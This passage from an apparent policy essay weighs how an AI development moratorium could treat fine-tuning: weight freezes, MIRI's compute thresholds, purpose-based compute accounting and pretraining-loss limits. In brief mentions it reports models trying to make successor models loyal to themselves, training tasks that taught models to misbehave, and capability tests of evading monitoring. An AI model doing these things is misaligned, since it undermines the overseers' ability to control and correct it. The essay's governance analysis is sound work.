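Proposals for halting AI development also leave room for freezing weights on inference clusters. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes restrictions on post-training, as well as on training and inference, among the powers that governments may need. Although Scher and colleagues have strong reasons to want a total ban, they leave small training runs legal.

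AI Futures Project comes closest to recommending the rule. The first of its four options for the United States is a temporary pause in which companies use their chips only to serve outside customers. This would rule out fine-tuning jobs, even paid ones, though the proposal doesn't mention them. AI Futures Project presents the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume, and suggests that skipping it might be best if catastrophic capabilities still seem far enough off.

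Freezing weights is attractive mainly because it needs almost no preparation. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check how they use their compute, and if the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers might suffice. An international version would have to be more robust. AI Futures Project thinks that unprepared countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a while, whereas prepared ones could modify the chips so that they do only inference. *AI 2040*, its plan for an international agreement, proposes modifying the chips and relies on a list of approved weights and inference programs. Operators who would otherwise face a shutdown would probably prefer a freeze.

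Even so, a freeze does not prevent two pitfalls that AI Futures Project identifies in an inference-only pause. Companies might generate large amounts of training data during the pause and save it for later, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. The freeze may also be stricter than necessary. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes a checkable property that ordinary inference has and frontier training necessarily lacks. If the method works, inspectors could rule out frontier training without requiring every weight to stay fixed.

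### What customers would lose

The obvious objection to a freeze is that it would block useful fine-tuning. OpenAI reported in April 2024 that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its fine-tuning service since August 2023. The job site Indeed, for example, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to write to job seekers about suitable vacancies. It shortened its prompts by 80 percent and went from sending fewer than one million messages a month to about 20 million.

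OpenAI also gave the example of SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that had GPT-4 fine-tuned for customer-service conversations in Korean. The quality of the tuned model's summaries was 35 percent higher than ordinary GPT-4's, and its accuracy at recognizing what a caller wanted was 33 percent higher. In another of OpenAI's examples, Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, had a custom model trained on American case law, and lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97 percent of the time.

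These are results from 2024 that a seller chose to showcase, and they compare tuned models with a base model far weaker than current ones. An untuned 2026 model might well handle Korean phone calls better than the tuned GPT-4 did. More recent evidence is mixed. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, describes customized open models in production use at companies that want lower costs and more control. Microsoft's blog counted hundreds of customers for its fine-tuned GPT-4o models, so losing them would upset many businesses, though only a tiny part of Microsoft's customer base. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, so the platform probably doesn't bring in much of its revenue.

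The harm would also depend on what happens to existing fine-tuned models. If the first list included them, Indeed and SK Telecom could keep the models they had. Providers usually retire a fine-tuned model when they replace its base model. They would replace fewer base models under a moratorium, so a custom model might last for years. The harm would be mainly to new customers and to existing ones whose needs had changed.

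### Repairing a frozen model

A provider that can't retrain a model has other ways to deal with unsafe behavior. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company first changed the model's system prompt, then on April 28 began restoring the previous version. A freeze would permit both steps if the older version was on the list. It would also have kept the bad update from reaching users.

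Some flaws have been present in every listed version, so the provider can't go back to a better one, but it can screen the model's inputs and outputs. In 2025 Anthropic tested filters designed to detect attempts to extract dangerous information from a model. They reduced the share of test attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and required about 24 percent more computation. However, the filters are themselves trained models, and a provider may need to retrain them as attackers find new methods, so anyone who drafts a freeze would soon have to decide whether it applies to filters. An exception seems sensible, since a small filter that only outputs a risk score can't do much else, but it would weaken a rule whose main advantage is that it has no exceptions.

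If filtering isn't enough, the provider has to withdraw the model. AI Futures Project recommends that a company that catches its models doing something clearly misaligned, such as trying to make the next model loyal to themselves, take them out of service until good mitigations are available. This is easy to do with one of twenty models, but withdrawing the one that hospitals and banks have built their systems around would be very disruptive. A strict freeze would need an emergency procedure for adding a repaired model to the list.

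### What prompts can replace

Defenders of a freeze can reply that customers can get much of what fine-tuning provides without it. Stale knowledge is the easiest problem to solve this way. A model with a search tool can look up today's prices or last month's court ruling, and the operator can correct a document much faster than it can retrain a model.

Better prompts can also replace some training. GEPA, a method from 2025, has a language model read records of its own attempts at a task, work out what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. In its developers' tests, GEPA did better on average than an adapter trained on 24,000 attempts with GRPO, a common RL method. Its lead was as much as 20 percent on some tasks, and it used up to 35 times fewer attempts. The tests covered only a handful of tasks, and GRPO might have caught up with more training. But the results suggest that customers who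 can't change the weights don't necessarily have to accept a worse product.

Prompts can even let a model translate into a language that barely appears in any training data. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt of roughly 250,000 tokens containing a Kalamang grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. This is encouraging for small languages, though translating test sentences is much less demanding than running a health advice line in Kalamang.

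The extra computation is usually affordable. Suppose a company like Indeed had to add 4,000 tokens to each of its 20 million monthly messages, using the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model:

2 × (70 × 10^9) × 4,000 × (20 × 10^6) ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

That would occupy sixteen H100s for about eight days a month at the earlier idealized speed, or far less time if every message began with the same 4,000 tokens and the provider cached them.

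Prompting is a poorer substitute for fine-tuning when a customer wants a small model to do the work of a large one, because with fixed weights the customer has to pay for the large model on every request. Prompting also works less well for skills that are easier to practice than to describe. Cursor's Tab model learned from millions of accepted and rejected suggestions when not to offer one, which would be hard to write down as instructions.

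### Moving fine-tuning elsewhere

A middle option would keep the weights fixed on inference clusters and move fine-tuning to separate, supervised facilities. The software company would send its tickets to one of these facilities, which would hold a copy of the approved base model. Inspectors would oversee the job and record the fingerprint of the finished adapter. The treaty body would add the adapter to the list, and the provider would load it onto its ordinary serving chips. Inspectors at the inference cluster could still treat any training there as a violation.

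The facility could be small. With LoRA, the ticket job takes about nine minutes on sixteen H100s, so 32 chips could in principle complete more than 100,000 such jobs a year. At a tenth of that efficiency, the same number of jobs would need 320 chips. Concentrating the work in a few places would make close supervision affordable.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also shows how an outsider might check a fine-tuning job. The provider divides the training run into blocks and records the state at each boundary. The customer can then recompute any block inside a protected part of a chip and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences. Each block depends only on its boundary states, so a checker can test many blocks at once without repeating the run from the beginning.

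*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The provider first commits to a manifest that specifies which data it may use and how much, where the adapter goes in the model, and how training proceeds. It then proves that each step complied with the manifest. Such proofs weaken the claim that inspectors can check only frozen models.

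But rival states would need more assurance than ordinary customers. The protected chip areas in *Trusting What You Cannot See* depend on trust in chipmakers, and *A system overview* doubts that governments would trust a foreign one. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-center computation but could after about five years of serious effort. A freeze faces the same delay, though inspectors would have less to check.

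Someone would also have to take responsibility for the resulting models. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* disclaims any liability to customers for creating their fine-tuned models, which is normal for a business that lets people upload their own data. A treaty body that put such a model on its approved list would at least be vouching that its training had followed the rules.

Separate facilities would suit a company that wants a new adapter every few months. They would be much less useful for Cursor's five-hour cycle unless approval were almost automatic, and they could not support a service that trains a temporary adapter for each question. Hospitals and banks might refuse to send their records to another site, particularly one with foreign inspectors.

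Inspectors at these facilities would also need grounds for refusing a job. If they accepted work of any size and for any purpose, they would be observing training without restricting it. The treaty would therefore still need to limit how much computation a job may use, what it may be for or how much it may improve the model.

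## The case for a compute allowance for small training

The simplest reason to refuse a fine-tuning job is that it uses too much computation. A treaty could set a limit high enough for ordinary customer work and let providers run anything below it without approval, so that inspectors could concentrate on larger jobs. Most fine-tuning could then stay on the inference clusters where it happens now. The most developed proposal of this kind is the draft agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. MIRI's May 2026 summary keeps the same numbers.

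### The limits in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues set separate limits for pre-training and post-training. They count any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect as post-training, whatever the method. Without that rule, a company could train a 70-billion-parameter model from 2025 on another two trillion tokens of raw text and call the work pre-training, which has a limit ten times higher.

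The rules depend on how many FLOP a run uses:

| Size of the run | Post-training, including any training of an older model | Pre-training of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Report, approval and listed methods only | Report, approval and listed methods only |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Banned | Report, approval and listed methods only |
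| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

Operators count the operations they performed or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Switching to a lower-precision number format therefore doesn't lower the count.

Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, the operator must report its code, its data and its expected FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on a whitelist, which the treaty's technical body maintains. That body can ask for copies of the model during the run and order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities or behavior.

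This makes the step at 10^22 FLOP very steep. A provider can run a job of 9 × 10^21 FLOP without telling anyone, but a job of 1.1 × 10^22 needs permission from two rival governments and opens the training data to outside staff. A bank or hospital would probably shrink its job to fit. (Whether several runs on one model should count together is a separate problem.)

The technical body can also make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception can let a supervised run exceed 10^24 FLOP, or make approval the default for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft, the purpose of training therefore matters only for large runs, which are also subject to a size limit.

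### What the limits allow

Full fine-tuning takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so for the 70-billion-parameter model the lower limit works out at

10^22 / (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 24 billion tokens

| | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 24 billion tokens | 240 billion tokens |
| LoRA | 36 billion tokens | 360 billion tokens |
| Share of the model's pre-training compute | 0.16 percent | 1.6 percent |
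| Time on 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 73 days |
| Time on 10,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Twenty-four billion tokens is roughly 18 billion words, or 180,000 long books. The software company could train on 16 million support tickets instead of 20,000 without having to notify anyone. If the compute for RL includes both generating attempts and training on them, 10^22 FLOP covers about 18 billion tokens, or 3.6 million attempts of 5,000 tokens each. The Thinking Machines experiment with 10,000 mathematics problems used 320,000 attempts.

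So nearly all the customer fine-tuning that providers sell today would be legal without paperwork. The exceptions would be jobs close to continued pre-training, like the larger ones that AWS offers on its Nova models. If an engineering firm wanted to train the 70-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of its own records, the job would take 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, so the firm would need approval from both governments.

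The money involved is small too. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of 10^24 FLOP at around a million dollars. At that rate, a run at the lower limit costs about $10,000, and the largest legal post-training run about $100,000.

A FLOP limit is stricter for larger models. With 10^22 FLOP, a developer can train a model with 7 billion active parameters on 240 billion tokens, but a model with a trillion on only 1.7 billion tokens. This is useful if the largest models are also the most dangerous, though a larger model may need fewer examples to learn the same thing.

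A commercial inference cluster can have thousands of chips, so work that would take a week on sixteen chips can be done much faster there. With 10,000 H100s, an operator could go from the largest unsupervised run to the largest legal one in under three hours. Hardware capacity does little to enforce the limit on such a cluster, so enforcement depends on what inspectors can detect.

### Reasons for allowing small runs

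By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and developers have published the weights of many such models. No treaty can recall those files, so people who have copies will go on using them and can fine-tune them on a handful of chips. Large modifications take far more hardware, so a treaty has a realistic chance of preventing them, which is the purpose of the separate limit at 10^23 FLOP.

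The draft requires monitoring only for groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Smaller groups would be very hard to find. A ban on all training would therefore bind commercial providers, whose chips inspectors can see, while people with a few chips in an office kept fine-tuning open models. This is a good argument for allowing small updates to open models. The argument is much weaker for closed models, because only the developer and its partners hold the weights, so a freeze on their clusters could stop the fine-tuning.

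Even for open models, the 16-chip limit enforces the training ban less well than it first appears to. Scher and colleagues estimate that someone with undeclared chips could reach 10^22 FLOP but would find 10^24 somewhat impractical, since it would take 16 H100s two years. But the ban on further training of an existing model starts at 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips could reach in 73 days. The drafters accept that the limit may have to come down, perhaps to eight chips, which would double the time.

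They also want to keep hobbyists from breaking the rule by accident. A single H100 needs 117 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's summary describes an H100 as three to ten times as powerful as most consumer hardware, so a home computer would have to run continuously for about one to three years, which is too long for anyone to do by accident.

The evidence that 10^22 FLOP is safe is weaker. Scher and colleagues observe that models trained at that scale have so far appeared innocuous. This is fair evidence about small models trained from scratch, but little evidence about adding 10^22 FLOP of training to one of the best models in the world, which is the case that matters for an inference cluster. MIRI acknowledges that researchers understand the effect of compute on capability much less well for post-training than for pre-training.

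### Why limit compute instead of capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities until someone has trained it. If it turns out to be superintelligent, it may then be too late to contain it. An operator can, however, calculate a run's FLOP beforehand from the size of the model and the number of tokens. Outsiders can check the figure against the chips, and compute tracks capability reasonably well as long as methods stay the same.

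The danger of discovering a harmful skill too late is a strong reason to limit compute when a company trains a large new model. This reason is weaker for a helpdesk adapter, because if tests showed that the adapter had given the model such a skill, the provider could delete it before any customer used it. A compute limit still has the smaller benefit of avoiding tests on thousands of harmless adapters.

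A compute allowance also has a diplomatic advantage. Scher and colleagues point out that arms control treaties often use numerical caps because they leave less room for dispute than verbal descriptions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Compute is a somewhat weaker measure of potential harm than yield, because an explosion's yield is closely related to the destruction it would cause, while 10^22 FLOP of training can produce a better translator or a better hacker.

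### How earlier compute limits treated fine-tuning

Most earlier compute thresholds pick out new models for closer scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which developers above a threshold face strict oversight and audits. Under rules like these, fine-tuning matters mainly because it might push a model over the threshold.

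In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) advised regulators not to count fine-tuning compute. They argued that the research linking compute to performance covers only pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the compute. The largest share they knew of for a general-purpose model was 14 percent. They also thought it impractical to measure compute again every time a customer fine-tuned a model. The EU partly disagreed. A recital to the AI Act counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation toward the total if they take place before the model's release.

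A moratorium reverses Heim and Koessler's argument about size, because the compute that regulators could reasonably ignore while companies were pre-training new models becomes most of what is left to regulate once they stop. One percent of the 70-billion-parameter model's pre-training compute is 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the level at which supervision would begin under the MIRI draft. Fourteen percent is 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly nine times the most that the draft allows for post-training.

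The amount has probably grown as well. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* explains that pre-training once took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, but developers now rely heavily on synthetic data, on training smaller models to imitate larger ones, and on post-training for reasoning.

Heim and Koessler's practical objection still holds, because thousands of customers may fine-tune the same model. The MIRI draft partly avoids it by setting a separate limit for post-training. A provider that wants to fine-tune an open model needs to know only how much compute the new run will use, not how much the original developer used.

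### Are the limits too low or too high?

Readers of MIRI's post on the thresholds have criticized them both as too strict and as too lax. One commenter noted that the draft treaty would ban new training at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP in SB 53, California's law on frontier models. Officials might dismiss a treaty that bans training too small to face scrutiny under their current laws. But the commenter wanted MIRI's proposal to succeed, and suspected that the legal thresholds were based more on politics than on safety analysis.

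At least one large developer has moved toward lower thresholds. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that the company had trained most of its Claude models of that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He warned that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, but as a threshold for regulation, and it is still ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training outright.

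Raising the ban threshold to 10^25 would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to pre-train a new model, but it would barely affect customers who fine-tune existing ones, since they depend on the limits at 10^22 and 10^23. The ticket job uses about an eight-hundredth of the 10^22 limit. A negotiator could think the ban on new models far too strict and still not object to the allowance for small training.

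Others worry that the limits are too high. Another commenter on MIRI's post thought it possible to build superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. On the 70-billion-parameter model, that is about eight jobs the size of the ticket job. The commenter concluded that nobody could enforce a limit low enough to prevent this, so a plan shouldn't depend on one. This seems right, but it is an equally strong objection to a freeze on inference clusters, because anyone with a single chip and an open model could do the dangerous work elsewhere.

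MIRI openly calls its choice of thresholds a gamble. It would set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, betting that this isn't enough to build superintelligence with the methods and data available before the agreement. It would leave training below 10^22 FLOP unsupervised, betting that this won't be enough even if some people secretly keep improving the methods. It would also allow 10^23 FLOP of post-training, betting that this won't be enough even on top of the best existing model. MIRI argues that nobody knows where the danger begins, and that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead should brake. That is a reasonable argument for low thresholds, but it doesn't justify any particular number.

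### Better methods and a fixed number

The most serious objection to any fixed limit is that people keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability level fall by a factor of three each year, and MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster. They imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after they published the draft. By then, at the slower rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 3 × 10^24 or 9 × 10^24 FLOP when they wrote it. The first of those years has already passed. DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

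News of Claude's training compute has added to this worry. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities need. By Nesov's rough estimate, matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit for new models. That gap would close in a little over four years if methods kept improving threefold a year, or in two years if they improved tenfold a year.

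The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limits. For the unsupervised tier, a limit that kept pace with threefold yearly progress would shrink like this:

| Years after the start | Limit for unsupervised runs | Full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^22 FLOP | 24 billion tokens |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 2.6 billion tokens |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 290 million tokens |
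| 6 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 33 million tokens |

The ticket job trains on 30 million tokens, so after six years it would barely fit within the allowance. A year later, the software company would need permission from the US and Chinese governments to fine-tune its helpdesk model. This is a rough guide, because the threefold figure describes training a model to a given level of capability, and fine-tuning methods may improve faster or more slowly. But an allowance that kept shrinking to match progress in methods would eventually exclude the work it was meant to protect.

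Scher and colleagues would therefore try to stop the progress itself. Their draft restricts research that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose models or greatly reduce the compute they need. Inspectors of runs above 10^22 FLOP would also reject any method not on the whitelist. If these measures worked, the limits could stay unchanged for years.

It is hard to be confident that they would. Progress sometimes comes suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, roughly two years' progress at once. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about a similar advance in fine-tuning, which might arrive with little warning. The whitelist doesn't help with runs below 10^22 FLOP, because nobody inspects their code. In 2025 the drafters judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance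 AI research much by themselves, but McCandlish now expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work of improving algorithms. Under a moratorium, the models doing that work could be running legally on inference clusters.

Measuring the result of training would automatically account for better training methods. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers one such measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on it. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on later RL. A company could use its whole allowance on RL and make the model considerably better at programming without changing the loss.

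If research restrictions fail, the draft relies on changing the limits. The technical body can revise them, but the United States and China each have a veto. In an emergency, its director-general can change them immediately for up to thirty days, and both countries must agree to keep the change after that. The veto prevents either country from loosening the rules by itself, but one government could also use it to block a lower limit and protect its own cloud companies.

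The limits might sometimes need to rise as well. Heim and Koessler suggest raising a threshold if experience shows that the models above it pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brings too many small developers within its scope. To decide whether to raise or lower a limit, the technical body would need evidence about what training of a given size can do. Scher and colleagues' proposal lets it test models for this purpose, but only those from declared training, and runs below 10^22 FLOP need no declaration. Unless it also collected and tested a sample of small updates, it would set the lower limit mostly by guesswork.

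## The case for judging updates by their purpose or by measured capability

A regulator could also judge a training job by its purpose, or by what the model can do afterwards, instead of by its size. The support-ticket job would probably pass either test. Both tests are more directly tied to what a moratorium is meant to prevent than a FLOP limit is.

The most detailed versions of these tests come from a debate in late 2026 about "pacing", which means slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. Some are commitments companies could make voluntarily. All would let some frontier training continue, so a treaty that banned it would have to adapt them.

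### Accounting for compute by purpose

Dean and Larsen want AI companies to limit the share of their compute that goes into making AI more capable. To show that it was keeping to the limit, a company would log every job on its chips, including the chip type, the time and the chip-hours used. For research, it would also record who owns the job, which code and datasets it uses, and which other jobs or AI agents it starts. For customer traffic, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange feeds into training. It would also keep the transcript, unless the customer has a no-retention agreement.

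The company then converts all the chip-hours to a common unit, and a mixture of AI and human classifiers sorts the jobs. The capabilities category is deliberately broad. It takes in any work that makes AI more capable, even if the same work also makes it safer. The main examples are training better models, experimenting with algorithms, preparing data, and running models internally to help with any of these. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a made-up company before and after it slows down:

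| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66 to 20 percent.

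The company might publish these figures every two weeks, together with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work. An independent auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen want companies to be legally liable for false figures, for example by including the figures in their financial disclosures. They concede that the basic audit wouldn't withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even then.

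Part of this is already happening voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think this most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover. They intend the year to be used to set up a more durable arrangement, and they suggest two, one of which is MIRI's international agreement. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

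An error of 6 percent may be acceptable in a scheme for slowing down, but it is enormous by the standards of a moratorium. Suppose a company with a million H100s misclassifies 6 percent of its chip-hours in one two-week report:

1,000,000 chips × 336 hours × 0.06 ≈ 20 million chip-hours

At the chip speed that MIRI's drafters assume, that is about 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to pre-train the 70-billion-parameter model eleven times. The support-ticket job takes about 3.5 chip-hours, so nearly six million such jobs would fit within the same margin. An auditor could use such accounts to check whether a company has moved most of its chips to serving customers, but not to rule out a prohibited training run.

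### Where customer updates would fall

None of Dean and Larsen's categories mentions customer fine-tuning. The classifications below apply their definitions to cases they don't list.

The ticket job is hard to classify, and the answer depends heavily on what the provider later does with the tickets and the adapter. The job is work for a customer, but the category for serving customers covers inference, and this is training. Read literally, the capabilities category would include it, since a model that answers tickets better has become more capable at something. But Dean and Larsen say the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains out of compute they have labeled as something else. By that standard, the job is harmless if the provider keeps the tickets and the adapter away from its own models. If the provider later adds the tickets to the training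 data for its next general model, the job starts to look like data preparation.

An adapter that learns one user's writing habits would be classified the same way as the ticket adapter, with the same condition. Personalization through a file of notes is just customer traffic.

Retraining a general model on user data is a much clearer case. The updates are capabilities work, and so is the customer traffic that feeds them. If Cursor came under such a scheme, both halves of its five-hour loop for Composer would count as capabilities work. This settles whether the attempts a model makes while serving users belong to the training run, which the MIRI draft leaves open. If the company in the table trained on all of its customer traffic after slowing down, its capabilities share would jump from 20 percent to 71, so it would have to train on a small sample of its traffic or none. A company that decided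 in March to train on January's conversations would also have to correct its January figures.

A purpose test also handles repairs better than a freeze does. Retraining a model to stop giving dangerous instructions would count as non-capabilities work, provided it had little effect on the model's other capabilities. Filters that check for misuse fall into a separate category.

### A limit on pretraining loss

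The other approach is to measure the model's capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. How well a model predicts text should then be a good guide to its general ability.

Pretraining loss measures that. It is the average of −log p, as in fine-tuning, but on text the model has never seen, and lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same measurement as e raised to the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

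OpenAI uses its own unpublished code as the test text. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 and 47 percent, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 percent. Because that range is close to 0.76, anyone enforcing a limit would have to measure the loss quite precisely.

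Under Pachocki's "common limits", developers would commit not to cross a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One example would be a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. The limits would apply to model development in general, and Pachocki doesn't say how they would apply to a customer's adapter.

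A FLOP limit loosens as training methods improve, but a limit on loss doesn't. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who thinks loss is therefore a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with −log p values that total 900. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,250 has a loss of 0.72 and looks far more advanced. It seems regulators could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters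 instead and using the same test text for everyone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble a shared test set fairly easily.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes the objections.

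For an inference cluster, the most important problem with a loss limit is that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 scores higher on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's history suggests that these gains can be large. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's reading of OpenAI's graph, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. If regulators had capped loss at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of that progress.

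Kaplan also warns that a company could, at almost no cost, make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues agree that this is possible but think auditors would catch the flagrant cases by reading the training code and data, and by training the model a little further to check for hidden abilities. Honest cases may be harder to judge. If a company trains its model on an objective other than next-token prediction, a high loss might reflect a real design choice, and it would be unclear whether the company was gaming the limit.

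Kaplan also objects that limiting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning (RL), which he thinks may be more dangerous. A badly designed task can teach a model to misbehave, as Cursor found with Composer. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A moratorium that banned pretraining but left a generous allowance for post-training would create much the same incentive.

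Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused methods an overhang. A company could use these methods to catch up quickly once the limit was lifted or broken, or someone else could steal them. Larsen and colleagues would add limits on research into pretraining methods.

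Kaplan would still track loss, but also what the model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Rupture Brief adds that Kaplan wants evaluators inside the companies as well as independent testers.

Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as a first step, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. But they think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a loss limit would do little to restrict the training that matters most on an inference cluster.

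### What the measures would show about an updated model

None of these authors works through the updates that a provider makes for its customers. Applied to them, the tests would probably give these results:

| Update | Purpose | Pretraining loss | Capability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for support tickets | Acceptable if the provider reuses nothing | No change | Little or no change |
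| Adapter trained on virology papers | Depends on the customer | No change | Small change overall, perhaps a large one in biology |
| Further pre-training on billions of tokens of raw text | Capabilities work if the provider keeps the result | Probably falls | Probably rises |
| Repeated RL on user feedback | Capabilities work | No change | Rises if the training succeeds |
| Retraining to remove a dangerous flaw | Acceptable if side effects are small | No change | Little change, or a slight fall |

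The loss column is nearly useless for fine-tuning, because every adapter and every RL version made from one base model has that model's pretraining loss. Measuring the loss again after the update wouldn't help much. A model fine-tuned on support tickets may well predict unseen code slightly worse than before, and an inspector who looked only at the loss would conclude that it had become less capable. Loss is useful for further pre-training on raw text, because the model is still learning to predict text, which is what loss measures.

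Testing the finished model is much more informative, but the choice of test matters. AI Futures Project suggests a general measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, perhaps with more weight on risky abilities. A general score would barely change if an adapter made a model much better at virology without affecting its other abilities. A regulator would therefore need specific tests for dangerous biological skills and for any other skill that could do great harm on its own.

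The speed of AI research depends on how a company uses its models, so an assessor has to study the company rather than a single model. METR did this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain, even though Anthropic had invited METR in. An assessment like this might be worth making a few times a year for each large company, but nobody could do one for each customer's adapter.

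### Misdescribed purposes

A purpose test has an obvious problem because it relies on the operator to describe the purpose. AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult even to separate safety research from capabilities research, because the companies know much more about their own work and most research is probably a mixture. Fine-tuning has the same ambiguity. Even if a bank's purpose is genuine, a model that practices on the bank's old software may become a better programmer in general.

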